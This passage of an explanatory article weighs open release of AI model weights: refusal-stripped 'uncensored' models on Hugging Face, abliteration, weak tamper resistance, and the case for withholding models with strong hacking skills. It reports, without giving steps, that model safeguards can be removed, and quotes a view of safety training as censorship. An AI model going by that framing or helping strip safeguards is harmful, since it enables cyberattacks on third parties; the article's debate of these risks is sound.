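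Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily break that rule. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking, but other models with similar descriptions stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed that model and not the others.

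Determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, sees a difference between that and offering models without safeguards to everyone. Once such a model is public, most people need only download it, however many steps the original modification took.

### The case for open release

Meta argues that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and that open releases help advance safety research across the field. Casper and colleagues also value wider research and less concentrated power, though they think tamper resistance can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. On this view, weak tamper resistance is a reason to improve defences and monitoring, but not to give up benefits that reach far more people than there are attackers.

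Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls a model without them an "answering machine" and regards safety training as censorship. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that the benefits don't make up for the risks, and that whoever publishes such a model loses control of it. Neither has good figures, since nobody can monitor how people use models on their own computers.

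Another argument is that restricting one model achieves little when others will soon match it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) makes this argument about Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic restricted to selected users. He reads a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that nobody can now keep such capabilities from malicious users.

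### The case for withholding the most capable models

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but withheld those of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, for reasons of security and performance, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the level of the best closed ones. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they also have commercial reasons for caution.

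In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe is more worried about open models than about stronger closed ones. He argues that criminals with private computing and no safeguards could direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. A closed model's provider can refuse requests and cut off accounts, so open models could add risk even if, as some claim, they only repeat what closed ones can already do.

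Advocates of withholding a model can agree with Uren that others will catch up and still consider the delay worthwhile. If open models are 4 to 7 months behind, software companies have that long to use the restricted model to find and fix flaws. The delay helps less in biology, where new vaccines and other protections can take much longer to develop. There, withholding one model would help mainly if other developers did the same.

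The Centre for Future Generations recognises that open models give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they would otherwise lack. It also worries that the dangers may become clear only after a major case of misuse, which could turn the public against openness altogether. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, says he feels torn. He would like researchers to study ways for users to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.
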